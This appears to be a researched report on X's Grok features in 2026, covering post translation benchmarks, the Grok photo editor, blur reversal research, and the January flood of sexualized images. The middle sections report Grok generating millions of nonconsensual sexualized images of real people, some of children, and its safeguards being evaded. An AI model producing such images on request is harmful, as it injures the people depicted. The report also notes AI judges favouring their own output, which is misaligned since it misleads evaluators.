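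Two AI models sorted the comments into opinions, tests of the function and everything else. He kept the 4,519 comments the models agreed on and checked a tenth of them by hand. Of the 3,045 opinions, 78 percent were positive, 18 percent negative and the rest neutral. People were happiest with the translation of posts and comments, at about 80 percent positive, and least happy with that of private messages, at 58 percent.

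These numbers measure enthusiasm, and the 679 comments that tested the function help explain it. Many users entered Morse code, Braille, internet abbreviations or strings of numbers. The app turned "73 76 79 86 69 89 79 85", a computer code for letters, into "I LOVE YOU". Few people tried long or complex everyday sentences. Users who enter a code know what the answer should be, so they can check it. He warns that seeing the app solve such puzzles may lead people to trust its translations from languages they can't read.

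The comments also came from posts in which the company promoted the function, one of which invited users to try coded text. Opinions elsewhere may have been less favorable. Even a high satisfaction score would not show that X's translations were accurate.

### Tests of other models

*Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what X does. It tested how well 15 models translated 1,002 Chinese texts, written in the style of social media posts, into English. The topics ranged from pets to celebrity news. A good translation had to convey both the meaning and the effect of the original. For example, the study suggests "The vibes are immaculate" for a Chinese expression that literally says an "atmosphere feeling" is "pulled full".

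An AI judge, trained partly on experts' ratings, scored each translation from 0 to 3. Gemini 3 did best. 90.8 percent of its translations scored 2 or 3, but only 38.3 percent scored 3. GPT-5 was close behind. Smaller models did much worse. In the Qwen3 family, the share scoring 2 or 3 fell from 69 percent for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to 50 percent for one with 8 billion and under 5 percent for the smallest.

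The judge agreed with human experts on 86 percent of a test sample when it only had to separate good translations from bad ones. Gemini 3 had supplied many of the ratings used to train the judge, which may have helped Gemini's score. The test left out posts that depend on a picture or an earlier conversation, which are common on X. In other respects, its texts were harder to translate than a normal feed, because an AI model had added slang and cultural references to many of them.

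The examples in *Last Translation Benchmark* are harder still. Contributors could submit a text only if nearly all of the systems shown to them failed on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42 percent of the 911 particularly difficult examples used for the main results, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 32 percent. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these figures do not mean that Gemini gets most ordinary posts wrong.

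In one example, which could easily have appeared on X, a Japanese user complains that their notifications are full of インプレゾンビ ("impression zombies"), slang for spam accounts that reply to popular posts to collect views. Most models translated it literally into Spanish as *zombis de impresiones*, which would leave a Spanish reader unsure what had annoyed the writer.

Errors of tone matter particularly in the quarrels that automatic translation has helped spread. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. People had already labeled the posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski then trained software to recognize these concerns, once on the English posts and once on the Polish translations.

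The software did almost as well in Polish. Its scores in the two languages typically differed by 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that translation preserves the general moral message of a large collection of posts, though a single post can still change a lot. In one case, an English writer asked whether it was wrong to have been "sleeping with her", and Claude chose a much coarser Polish verb, which an offended reader would blame on the writer.

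A separate check of about 2,000 translations found no problems in 94.6 percent, minor ones in 3.9 percent and clear errors in 1.5 percent. Those figures are probably slightly too favorable, because Claude Sonnet also did the checking. Zouhar and colleagues found that most models they used as general judges favored their own translations. Skórski had also refined the instructions to Claude for each platform, and X has not disclosed its instructions to Grok.

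### The evidence on Grok itself

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested the language comprehension of three models, including Grok-3, with short questions in 12 languages. One example says that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. Each model went through the questions 40 times in every language, and 40 native speakers of each language answered them too. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers for the native speakers and for Grok-3.

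| Language | Native speakers | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 92 |
| English | 94 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 91 |
| Russian | 97 | 91 |
| Dutch | 95 | 89 |
| Catalan | 94 | 87 |
| Chinese | 97 | 86 |
| Turkish | 96 | 85 |
| German | 94 | 82 |
| Arabic | 95 | 79 |
| Greek | 94 | 66 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 |

Grok-3 scored lowest in Japanese. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the other two models tested, also scored lowest in Japanese, so the weakness was not specific to Grok. xAI has released several newer models since then, and X has not named the one it uses to translate posts. The test also did not involve translation. The result is a reason to check Japanese separately, but a poor guide to how well X translates it now.

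Recent translation tests have not included Grok, which is not among the 29 models in *Last Translation Benchmark* or the 15 in *Beyond Literal Translation*. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used Grok 4.3 as a secondary judge, which is a different task from translating posts on X. The paper also notes that Grok 4.3 has no model card, a developer's description of a model and its test results. The nearest one was for Grok 4.1.

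Bier's April statement that the translations had improved substantially within a couple of months therefore rests on X's word alone. Some outlets repeated it as fact. For example, nnewstech's *Breaking Language Barriers* (2026) reported that Grok had undergone "significant performance enhancements".

The claim is plausible. The Qwen3 results show how much a larger model can help with social media posts, and X may have switched to a larger or newer version of Grok. The company had also been translating posts for American users since 2025, so it had plenty of opportunity to find and fix common mistakes.

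The known errors neither confirm nor refute Bier's claim. Modi's message dates from just before the period Bier described, and the mistake over the game title came after automatic translation began. A system can improve a lot and still make both kinds of mistake, particularly in a language with as few speakers as Dhivehi.

It is also unclear whether Grok is better than the Google system it replaced. Google Translate passed only about 2 percent of the hardest examples in *Last Translation Benchmark*, far behind the best language models. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model, did no better. Switching to a language model therefore doesn't guarantee better translations, and the result depends on which model X runs.

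X could test Bier's claim with a fairly small study. It could translate the same few hundred posts in each language with the January and April versions of Grok, then ask bilingual readers to compare the results without telling them which version produced which. The sample would need to include replies, posts with pictures and posts in languages with few speakers. X would also have to count invented statements separately from awkward wording, because the average translation could improve while invented accusations like the one in Modi's message remained just as common.

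## How the photo editor works

X's Photo Editor combines ordinary editing tools with Grok. The ordinary tools change only the part of a picture the user selects. Grok generates a new picture from a typed instruction, so it can alter details the user never mentioned.

### From choosing a picture to posting it

Bier announced the editor with a short demonstration video. In *X unveils Grok-powered photo editor for editing images with text commands*, Panchbhai describes a user who types "Exhibit this painting in a museum" and later blurs the faces of the people in the picture.

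To edit a photo, a user starts a post in the iPhone app, adds a picture and opens the editor. A screenshot in Roboin's *X releases a new Photo Editor on iOS* shows icons for going back, cropping, adding text, drawing, blurring and saving. The blur screen is headed "Draw blur", which suggests that users paint over the area they want to hide and that the app does not detect faces itself. None of the icons is for Grok, so the box for typing instructions to it is probably elsewhere on the screen. After saving, the user presumably returns to the post and publishes it.

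X's previous editor did little more than crop pictures and add stickers, according to Roboin. People who wanted to hide part of a photo usually put a sticker over it or used another app.

Bier called the typed edits and the blur "unique to X", but that overstates how new the typed edits were. Google Photos had offered something similar since September 2025. Its users can ask Gemini, Google's AI model, to adjust a background or make other changes, as Engadget notes. The main difference is that Google Photos is an app for storing and editing a photo collection, while X's editor is part of writing a post, so the edited picture is about one tap from being public.

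Free accounts may not have access to typed edits. In January, xAI limited both generating and editing images with Grok on X to subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and the same rule may apply to the Photo Editor.

### What Grok does with a typed instruction

A drawing or blur tool changes the colors of only the selected pixels. An image model instead converts the whole picture into a compressed set of numbers, combines them with the typed instruction, and generates a complete new picture. Some models generate it piece by piece, much as a language model generates text word by word. Others start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the original picture and the instruction.

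In both designs, the model has to reproduce the parts that should stay the same. It usually gets close, but a face, a pattern or a line of small print can come out slightly different.

In Bier's example, Grok has to generate a museum wall, probably with a frame and lighting, and redraw the painting at a new size. Redrawing it could change a signature or an expression. The news reports of the demonstration don't mention whether anything changed.

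X has not described how the Photo Editor passes pictures to Grok. But xAI's *Image Editing*, a guide for outside developers, describes the same basic process, in which a developer sends a source image with a written prompt and receives an edited image. The guide also explains how to make successive edits, each starting from the previous result. Small unwanted changes can add up this way. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns about this for OpenAI's own model and advises pasting the approved edit into the original image if part of the picture must stay identical to the pixel.

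Some tools limit the problem by letting users mark the area to change with a mask. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image Quality* lists mask support for one of xAI's models. In August, xAI also released a "magic wand" that it says edits only the region a user points at. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) announces the wand for the Grok website and xAI's phone apps but does not mention X's Photo Editor. None of the launch reports describes a way to select an area for Grok in the Photo Editor either.

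### What xAI discloses about its image model

xAI last described the design of an image model in December 2024. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) introduced Aurora, an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" trained on billions of examples from the internet. "Autoregressive" means that it generates a picture one small piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it. In a mixture of experts, only some parts of the network work on each piece, which saves computing power. Aurora could also edit pictures that users supplied.

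xAI's newer models go by the name Grok Imagine, and the developer pages for them don't explain their architecture. They may still use Aurora's design, but xAI could equally have replaced it.

In May 2026, a month after the Photo Editor's launch, xAI's *Image Overview* described a model called grok-imagine-image. It could combine up to three source pictures in an edit and return up to 10 pictures per request, and xAI reviewed images against its content policy. By November, xAI's *Image & Video Overview* listed version 2.0, which accepts up to five source pictures and produces images at two sizes, 1K and 2K (roughly 1,000 or 2,000 pixels across). xAI charges developers $0.04 for each generated image, and edits cost more because it also charges for the source picture. None of the launch reports mentions a charge per edit for people using the Photo Editor.

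A reasonable guess is that the Photo Editor used grok-imagine-image or a closely related model in April and has since moved to version 2.0. But X credits only "Grok", so the limits for developers may not apply to the app.

### How much else in the picture changes

According to xAI, Image 2.0 ranked second for image editing on August 7 on Arena, a website where people compare the output of two models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters may well choose the more attractive picture without noticing that the model made a change nobody requested, such as removing a window in the background.

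*TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes directly. It gave five leading models 1,315 picture-and-instruction pairs. Five people then gave every result three ratings from 1 to 5, for how well the model had followed the instruction, how well it had left everything else alone, and how good the picture looked. An edit passed on each measure if its average rating was at least 4.5.

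Grok Imagine Pro, an xAI model, followed instructions in 46.9 percent of cases, the highest share of the five models. It left the rest of the image alone in 39.2 percent and met all three criteria in only 20 percent. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score, 22.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions almost as often as Grok but left the rest of the image alone in just 9.6 percent of cases.

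These scores would be much higher for everyday edits, because the researchers, most of them at Google, chose pictures and instructions that they expected to be difficult. On the hand-written instructions, the best model passed on nearly 80 percent of color changes, but the models generally passed on less than 20 percent of edits that moved a subject to a new setting. Bier's museum picture is an edit of the second type.

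Image-editing models can change far more of a picture than a small edit requires. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, not including Grok, on pictures of simple shapes where each instruction had exactly one correct result. It compared the number of pixels that visibly changed with the number that should have. When the edit covered about 6 percent of the picture or more, the models typically changed one to eight times the necessary area. For edits covering less than about 0.1 percent, they changed 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area.

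Suppose a user wants to recolor a spot of 700 pixels in a picture of about a million. If the model changed 50 times the necessary area, it would alter about 3 percent of the picture, and at 1,400 times it would alter nearly all of it. Many of these changes are slight shifts in color that people would hardly notice in a holiday photo. They would matter more in a chart or in a photo that someone posts as evidence.

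### Blurring, pixelating and covering

The blur tool changes only the area the user selects, so it avoids this problem. But the blurred area may still contain some of what the user wanted to hide.

A Gaussian blur, the most common kind, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This spreads the information out but doesn't remove all of it. Pixelation divides the area into blocks and fills each block with its average color. It destroys more information when the blocks are large, because many different pictures then have the same averages.

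In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to undo both methods. Their program starts with random noise as its guess, blurs it the same way as the published picture, and compares the two. It adjusts the guess and repeats this 5,000 times, until the blurred guess closely matches the published picture. The researchers tested the program on 400 images of license plates and used text recognition software to read the results.

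| Method | Characters read before reversal | Characters read after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter Gaussian blur | 35% | 88% |
| Heavier Gaussian blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Pixelation, a single block | 22% | 22% |

The software got 22 percent of the characters right even when the whole plate was a single color. The researchers suggest that it was guessing from the fixed format of European plates. The 4 × 4 pixelation therefore hid nearly everything on the plate.

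The figures are for an attacker who knew exactly which blurring method and settings had produced the picture. Someone who finds a blurred photo on X would have to guess these, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary risk.

Pixelation is less safe if an attacker can train software on other pixelated examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues did this with digits from photographed house numbers. The software recognized 55 percent of digits reduced to 4 × 4 blocks and 24 percent of those reduced to 2 × 2. The same approach can also identify blurred faces. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), software picked the right person from a set of 40 more than half the time after YouTube's tool had blurred the faces, compared with 2.5 percent of the time for random guessing.

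A solid cover, such as a black box, is safer than either method because it replaces every pixel it covers with the same color, leaving nothing to reverse. The rest of the picture can still reveal who someone is, though. For example, a soccer player with a covered face is easy to identify from the team uniform and number.

No one has published a test of X's blur, so its strength is unknown. The method is also uncertain, since Roboin describes the tool as both a blur and a mosaic (pixelation). TweakTown's *X's Grok AI now automatically translates posts and lets you edit photos* suggests using it to hide credit card and Social Security numbers. Any blur is a poor way to hide them, because each digit has only ten possible values and card numbers have a standard layout. Cropping the number out or covering it completely would be better. The drawing tool may be able to cover it if its lines are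 fully opaque.

The order of edits also matters. If a user blurs a face and then asks Grok for a change, Grok may replace the blur with a sharp, invented face. Bier's demonstration avoids this by blurring last, but by then Grok has presumably received the picture with the faces visible. Someone who wants to keep a card number from xAI as well as from readers can cover it before typing an instruction, then check that the cover is still there in the edited picture.

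### Labels and provenance data

It is unclear whether X labels pictures that Grok has edited in the Photo Editor. X has a "Made with AI" label, which authors can switch on themselves. Techweez's *X rolls out Made with AI label* (2026) reported in early March that X already tagged content made through the Grok chatbot.

X also adds the label to some pictures automatically. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) tested this two weeks before the editor launched by uploading one image each from Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. X labeled only the ChatGPT image. The author could not remove the automatic label, though users can remove a label they added themselves.

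C2PA, a standard for storing a picture's origin and editing history inside the file, may be part of the explanation. The internal name of X's notification about AI content includes "C2PA", and Grok's images did not support the standard. But Gemini's image did, and X still did not label it, so X must also use other criteria. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* quotes a March announcement about war videos in which Bier referred to metadata "(or other signals)" from AI tools.

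Roboin and Techweez could both be right, because X may tag pictures posted directly from the chatbot but fail to recognize a Grok picture that someone has saved and uploaded again. X handles Photo Editor pictures itself, so it could label Grok's edits without having to detect them. None of the launch reports says that it does, or mentions a visible watermark.

If Grok's images still lack C2PA data, a picture edited on X and copied to another site will carry no C2PA record of the edit. Pictures edited with Magic Eraser, Google Photos' tool for removing unwanted objects, do carry one, according to Roboin.

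A separate "Manipulated media" warning appeared in January for edited or fake pictures meant to mislead people, so it would hardly apply to a painting in an imaginary museum. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) reports that Instagram once confused photographers by putting AI labels on photos they had only cropped or lightly edited. X could avoid that mistake by labeling pictures Grok has regenerated but not those with only a drawn arrow or caption.

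### The "editable by Grok" field

Code that X published in May 2026 includes a field for whether an image is editable by Grok. Aras explains in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the field is among the results returned by Grox, the service that uses Grok to label posts. The field's name could mean that X permits Grok to edit the image, or just that the image would be good material for an edit. The published code doesn't include the instructions Grok receives for making this judgment, or show what X does with the answer.

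The field probably has little to do with the Photo Editor, which works on pictures before users post them. It would make more sense for the button described in Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), which lets users edit pictures that others have posted. X could use the field to decide which pictures get the button.

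## Limits on editing pictures of real people

X restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people before it released the Photo Editor in April 2026. Around New Year, users had prompted Grok to make sexualized images, very probably millions, of women, men and children. X wrote the restrictions for an older way of editing, in which users tagged Grok in a public reply, and it is unclear how many apply in the new editor.

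### Edits by public request

Until January, anyone could reply to a post, tag Grok's account and ask it to change the picture, as Engadget explains. The account then posted the result publicly, whether or not the person in the picture had agreed.

People usually tagged Grok under someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were under another user's post. These figures cover all requests, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

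The number of images Grok's account posted jumped after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. Musk's post may not explain the whole increase, because users had already begun sending many requests to undress people, and X had introduced a button for editing other people's pictures in 2025.

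### Estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made the highest estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for The New York Times, and Bouchaud sampled Grok's images for the research group AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, made an hourly count, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

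| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, all from January 1 to 7 | At least 41% sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000, not a complete collection | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
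| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample, 101 of them of children, and scaled these numbers up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted during the period. If the sample was random, chance alone would probably shift the estimated total of 3 million by no more than about 30,000 in either direction. The same calculation gives a less precise estimate for images of children, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images.

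Mistakes in sorting the images could matter more than chance. The Decoder describes the analysis as AI-assisted in its table, while SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson who called the sample "manually reviewed". Both can be true if people checked the software's results, but checking every image would provide much stronger evidence than checking a few.

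The definition also affects the total. According to Conger and colleagues, CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The person did not have to be real or to have objected, so Musk's bikini picture would meet the definition. heise online's *Analyses* calls all of the images "sexualized deepfakes", a stronger claim than the counts support. Given how people were using Grok, most of the images may well have shown real people who had not consented, but none of the four counts measured consent.

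The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to pick out the sexual ones, then reviewed a selection by hand. Its total is lower partly because it left out men and children and interpreted its results conservatively. The two estimates are consistent, and even the lower one comes to about 200,000 images a day.

Estimates for children are the least certain because both software and people have to guess ages from a picture. In Bouchaud's sample, Google's Gemini classified 2 percent of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, a group that included harmless pictures and possibly some adults. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15 percent of the sample. CCDH's figure was 0.5 percent. The samples cover different days and the researchers used different definitions, so the gap does not show that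 either count is wrong.

All four counts cover only what Grok's account posted publicly on X. They leave out anything people made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

### The restrictions X announced

X restricted Grok in two steps, on January 8 and January 14.

| Announced | Restriction | Who it covers | In the Photo Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Only paying users can create or edit images with Grok on X | Free accounts | Not documented |
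| January 14 | Grok's account will not edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis | All users, in every country | Not documented |
| January 14 | Grok will not generate images of real people in such clothing where they are illegal | All users in those places | Not documented |
| Not announced | A setting that stops others from editing one's photos | – | Not documented |

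The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* reports that the paywall covered all of xAI's image-generation tools, but TechSpot (2026) reports that it covered only image creation and edits through Grok's account on X. TechSpot's version is more likely, because Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app or website.

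Read literally, X's January 14 announcement does not cover the Photo Editor. DW quotes X as saying it had taken measures "to prevent the Grok account from allowing the editing" of such pictures. The Grok account is the one users tag in replies. In the Photo Editor, users type the instruction while writing a post, without tagging the account.

Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that the regional block, a separate measure, depends on local law. Someone in a place that allows such images would therefore face only the rule about Grok's account, and possibly neither rule when using the Photo Editor.

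X has probably built similar limits into the editor. Engadget's launch report described the January change more broadly, as removing Grok's ability to create images of real people in suggestive clothing. X would also have taken an obvious risk by releasing a second editing tool without the limits it had just placed on the first. But Engadget mentions the change as background and does not say that X confirmed it applies to the editor.

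Neither the January announcements quoted in the press nor Engadget's report mentions a setting to stop other people from editing one's photos. Such a setting could disable the edit button on a published picture, but it would do little to prevent edits made in the Photo Editor. Anyone can save a stranger's photo, open it in the editor and type an instruction, and X may be unable to tell that the photo belongs to someone else.

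Outsiders would also find it harder to measure abuse of the editor. Researchers could count the images in January because Grok's account had posted millions of them. Pictures from the Photo Editor appear under the user's name, among ordinary photos, and outsiders can't see the ones that are never posted.

### Whether the restrictions held

The paywall quickly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Paying users could still make the same requests during the six days before X announced the second set of restrictions.

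That second set did not fully work at first. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on January 15 that, according to several reports, people could still use Grok on X to undress people in existing pictures. TechSpot mentioned reports that the block was easy to get around.

A week later the block was working better. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in other close-fitting clothes. Grok's app and website continued to let people generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app still undressed real people. X's changes seem to have made the public account much safer but left the company's other products open to abuse.

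X had also promised to take down posts containing child sexual abuse or nonconsensual nudity, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On January 15, CCDH could still access 29 percent of the 101 images of children in its sample. That was only a day after the announcement, so the figure is little evidence of how many X removed later.

X offered little explanation. The Associated Press reported that early press questions received only the reply "legacy media lies". In its January 14 statement, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment on the estimates.

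These checks all date from January, so none covered the Photo Editor. A useful test would compare the editor with Grok's X account, using pictures of consenting adults, in several countries and with both free and paid user accounts.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Three teenagers have brought a class action against xAI, alleging that people used Grok to turn the teenagers' photos into child exploitation material. Engadget described the case as pending in April. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported on July 9 that new plaintiffs had joined a class action, probably the same one, against xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI, another developer of image models. The new plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. No source reports a ruling.

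In August, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action in federal court in California. The complaint, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then trains it on them. This has not been proved, but if it were, xAI would be responsible for more than weak filters.

xAI has also gone to court itself. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that this was the company's first such case and that xAI was facing suits arguing the opposite. Both sides could be partly right, since a user can be liable for making an illegal image and a company for releasing a tool that makes one on request.

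Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on November 23 (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). Their attorneys general argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The suits also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports. If a court accepts that the design itself harmed consumers, neither state has to show that the companies intended any particular image.

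The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, is also investigating X over the images. Engadget described the investigation as open in April, and no source has reported a decision since.

Other governments acted within weeks of the first images. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, according to Conger and colleagues. California announced its own investigation on January 14. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. X was still releasing new iPhone features in April, so Apple had not removed it permanently.

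### The EU ban on "nudification"

On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The most obvious targets are nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a realistic nude, but lawmakers also had Grok in mind. Belgium's minister for digital affairs backed what The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls the "Grok amendment".

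The ban does reach general tools like the Photo Editor, but such a tool is illegal only if its safeguards are inadequate. The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act. A company may not offer an AI system in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

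The Photo Editor is hardly intended for nudification, so only the second situation is likely to matter. After January, X could not plausibly argue that such requests to a Grok-based editor were unforeseeable. It is less clear whether users can reliably get the editor to produce prohibited images, because no one has published a test. If they can, the case would depend on X's safeguards.

The regulation's introductory notes suggest safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering instructions and pictures, and detecting abuse. These measures must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, so the editor would not automatically be illegal if someone evaded them once. However, the company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so ignoring a known gap would be harder to defend.

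Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, also concludes that the ban covers general image generators and chatbots, but only the part of the system that generates the prohibited content. X might then have to fix or switch off typed edits in the EU but could keep the drawing, text and blur tools. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's blocks on sexual requests as existing safeguards, but notes that users can get around those too. Regulators will have to decide how much evasion is acceptable before a safeguard is inadequate.

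For adults, the ban is narrower than X's January rule. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partial nudity that leaves those parts hidden, so many of the bikini pictures CCDH counted would fall outside it. Child sexual abuse material comes under a separate point, which has its own definition and applies regardless of consent.

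Ordinary edits, such as changing the background or contrast, remain legal even when the original photo is intimate, as long as they do not expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act. The law also bans businesses and other professional users from using AI for the purpose of making the prohibited material, but not from producing it by accident.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a group as big as SpaceX, that would probably be the percentage.

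Enforcement is at an early stage. National authorities share responsibility for it with the Commission's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and people can also complain or go to court. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

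On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding nudification apps. Its announcement does not mention X or Grok. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, and the final version may clarify what counts as an adequate safeguard for an editor like X's.

A second EU rule that took effect on December 2 also covers harmless edits. Providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August 2, 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Jarovsky notes an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. A typed request to brighten a photo might qualify, but Bier's museum picture almost certainly would not. Grok's images still lacked C2PA data in March, and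 X has not said whether Photo Editor pictures now carry such a mark.

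## How Custom Timelines and topic snoozing work

Custom Timelines let paying users choose a topic, but X decides which posts belong to it and which appear first. Snooze Topics, which lets users snooze a topic in the For You feed for 24 hours, also relies on X's list of topics.

### Setting up a feed

To add a feed on an iPhone, a subscriber swipes past For You, Following and any pinned Lists, then taps the plus icon and "Add Timelines". The choices include broad subjects such as science and politics and narrower ones such as K-pop and Formula 1. Each chosen topic becomes a tab on the home screen. Users can drag the topics to reorder them and switch between the feeds as they would between For You and Following.

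Biswas tried the feature for iGeeksBlog, a site about Apple products, and describes these steps in *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed*. Biswas could select up to 10 topics, and Business Today (2026), an Indian business magazine, reports the same limit. The limit is therefore fairly certain for the launch version, though X could have changed it since.

Social Media Today describes the list as 75 of the most discussed topics on X, so a hobby that few people post about may have no feed. X can add topics, and at launch Bier said the company was working on religions and expected to include them within two weeks, according to The Tech Outlook's *New Custom Timelines feature introduced on X (formerly Twitter)*.

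### How a post gets into a feed

In the announcement, part of which IBTimes UK reproduces, Bier credited "Grok's understanding of every post". X combines this with its existing personalization, as BeInCrypto explains. Grok works out what each post is about, and X then ranks the posts on a topic for each user, so two people who pin the same topic can see different posts. X's published code has a similar division, with Grox labeling posts and a model called Phoenix predicting how a user will react to them.

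Suppose someone watching a Formula 1 race posts, "Two laps too long on those softs, and now the safety car is out." A fan would know that "softs" are soft tires and that the driver should have changed them earlier. But the post doesn't name the sport, a team or a driver.

| Method | How it selects posts | Would it find this post? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for "Formula 1" | Looks for the words | No |
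| Hashtag such as #F1 | Relies on authors to add the tag | No |
| Following | Shows accounts the reader follows | Only if the reader follows the author |
| List | Shows accounts someone has chosen by hand | Only if the author is on the List |
| Custom Timeline | Grok labels the topic and X ranks the post for the reader | Yes, if Grok recognizes the topic and X ranks the post highly enough |

The other methods also let in irrelevant posts that Grok could leave out. Following and Lists would show the same author's posts about lunch, and a keyword search would return a joke about someone pushing a shopping cart like a Formula 1 driver.

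But Grok can also make mistakes. Formula 2, a junior series, also has soft tires and safety cars, so the post could easily be about a Formula 2 race. Social Media Today notes that the feeds' value will depend on how accurately Grok selects posts. No one has published a measurement of that accuracy.

X says the feature works even better for topics a user already engages with, probably because the user's history helps X guess which posts about a topic such as Formula 1 they will enjoy. Business Today presents this as an improvement in accuracy, but a user's history can hardly help Grok decide whether a post is about Formula 1. Someone who pins an unfamiliar topic to learn about it will probably get a less personal feed at first.

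Hashtags don't help a post get into a feed, according to OpenTweet (2026), a third-party guide last updated on August 31. The guide advises authors to write consistently about one subject so that the software can categorize their account. This is probably a guess, since X describes Grok as labeling posts, not accounts. An author's earlier posts could still help Grok label an ambiguous one, such as the complaint about soft tires, if X gives Grok those posts.

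### What users can and cannot control

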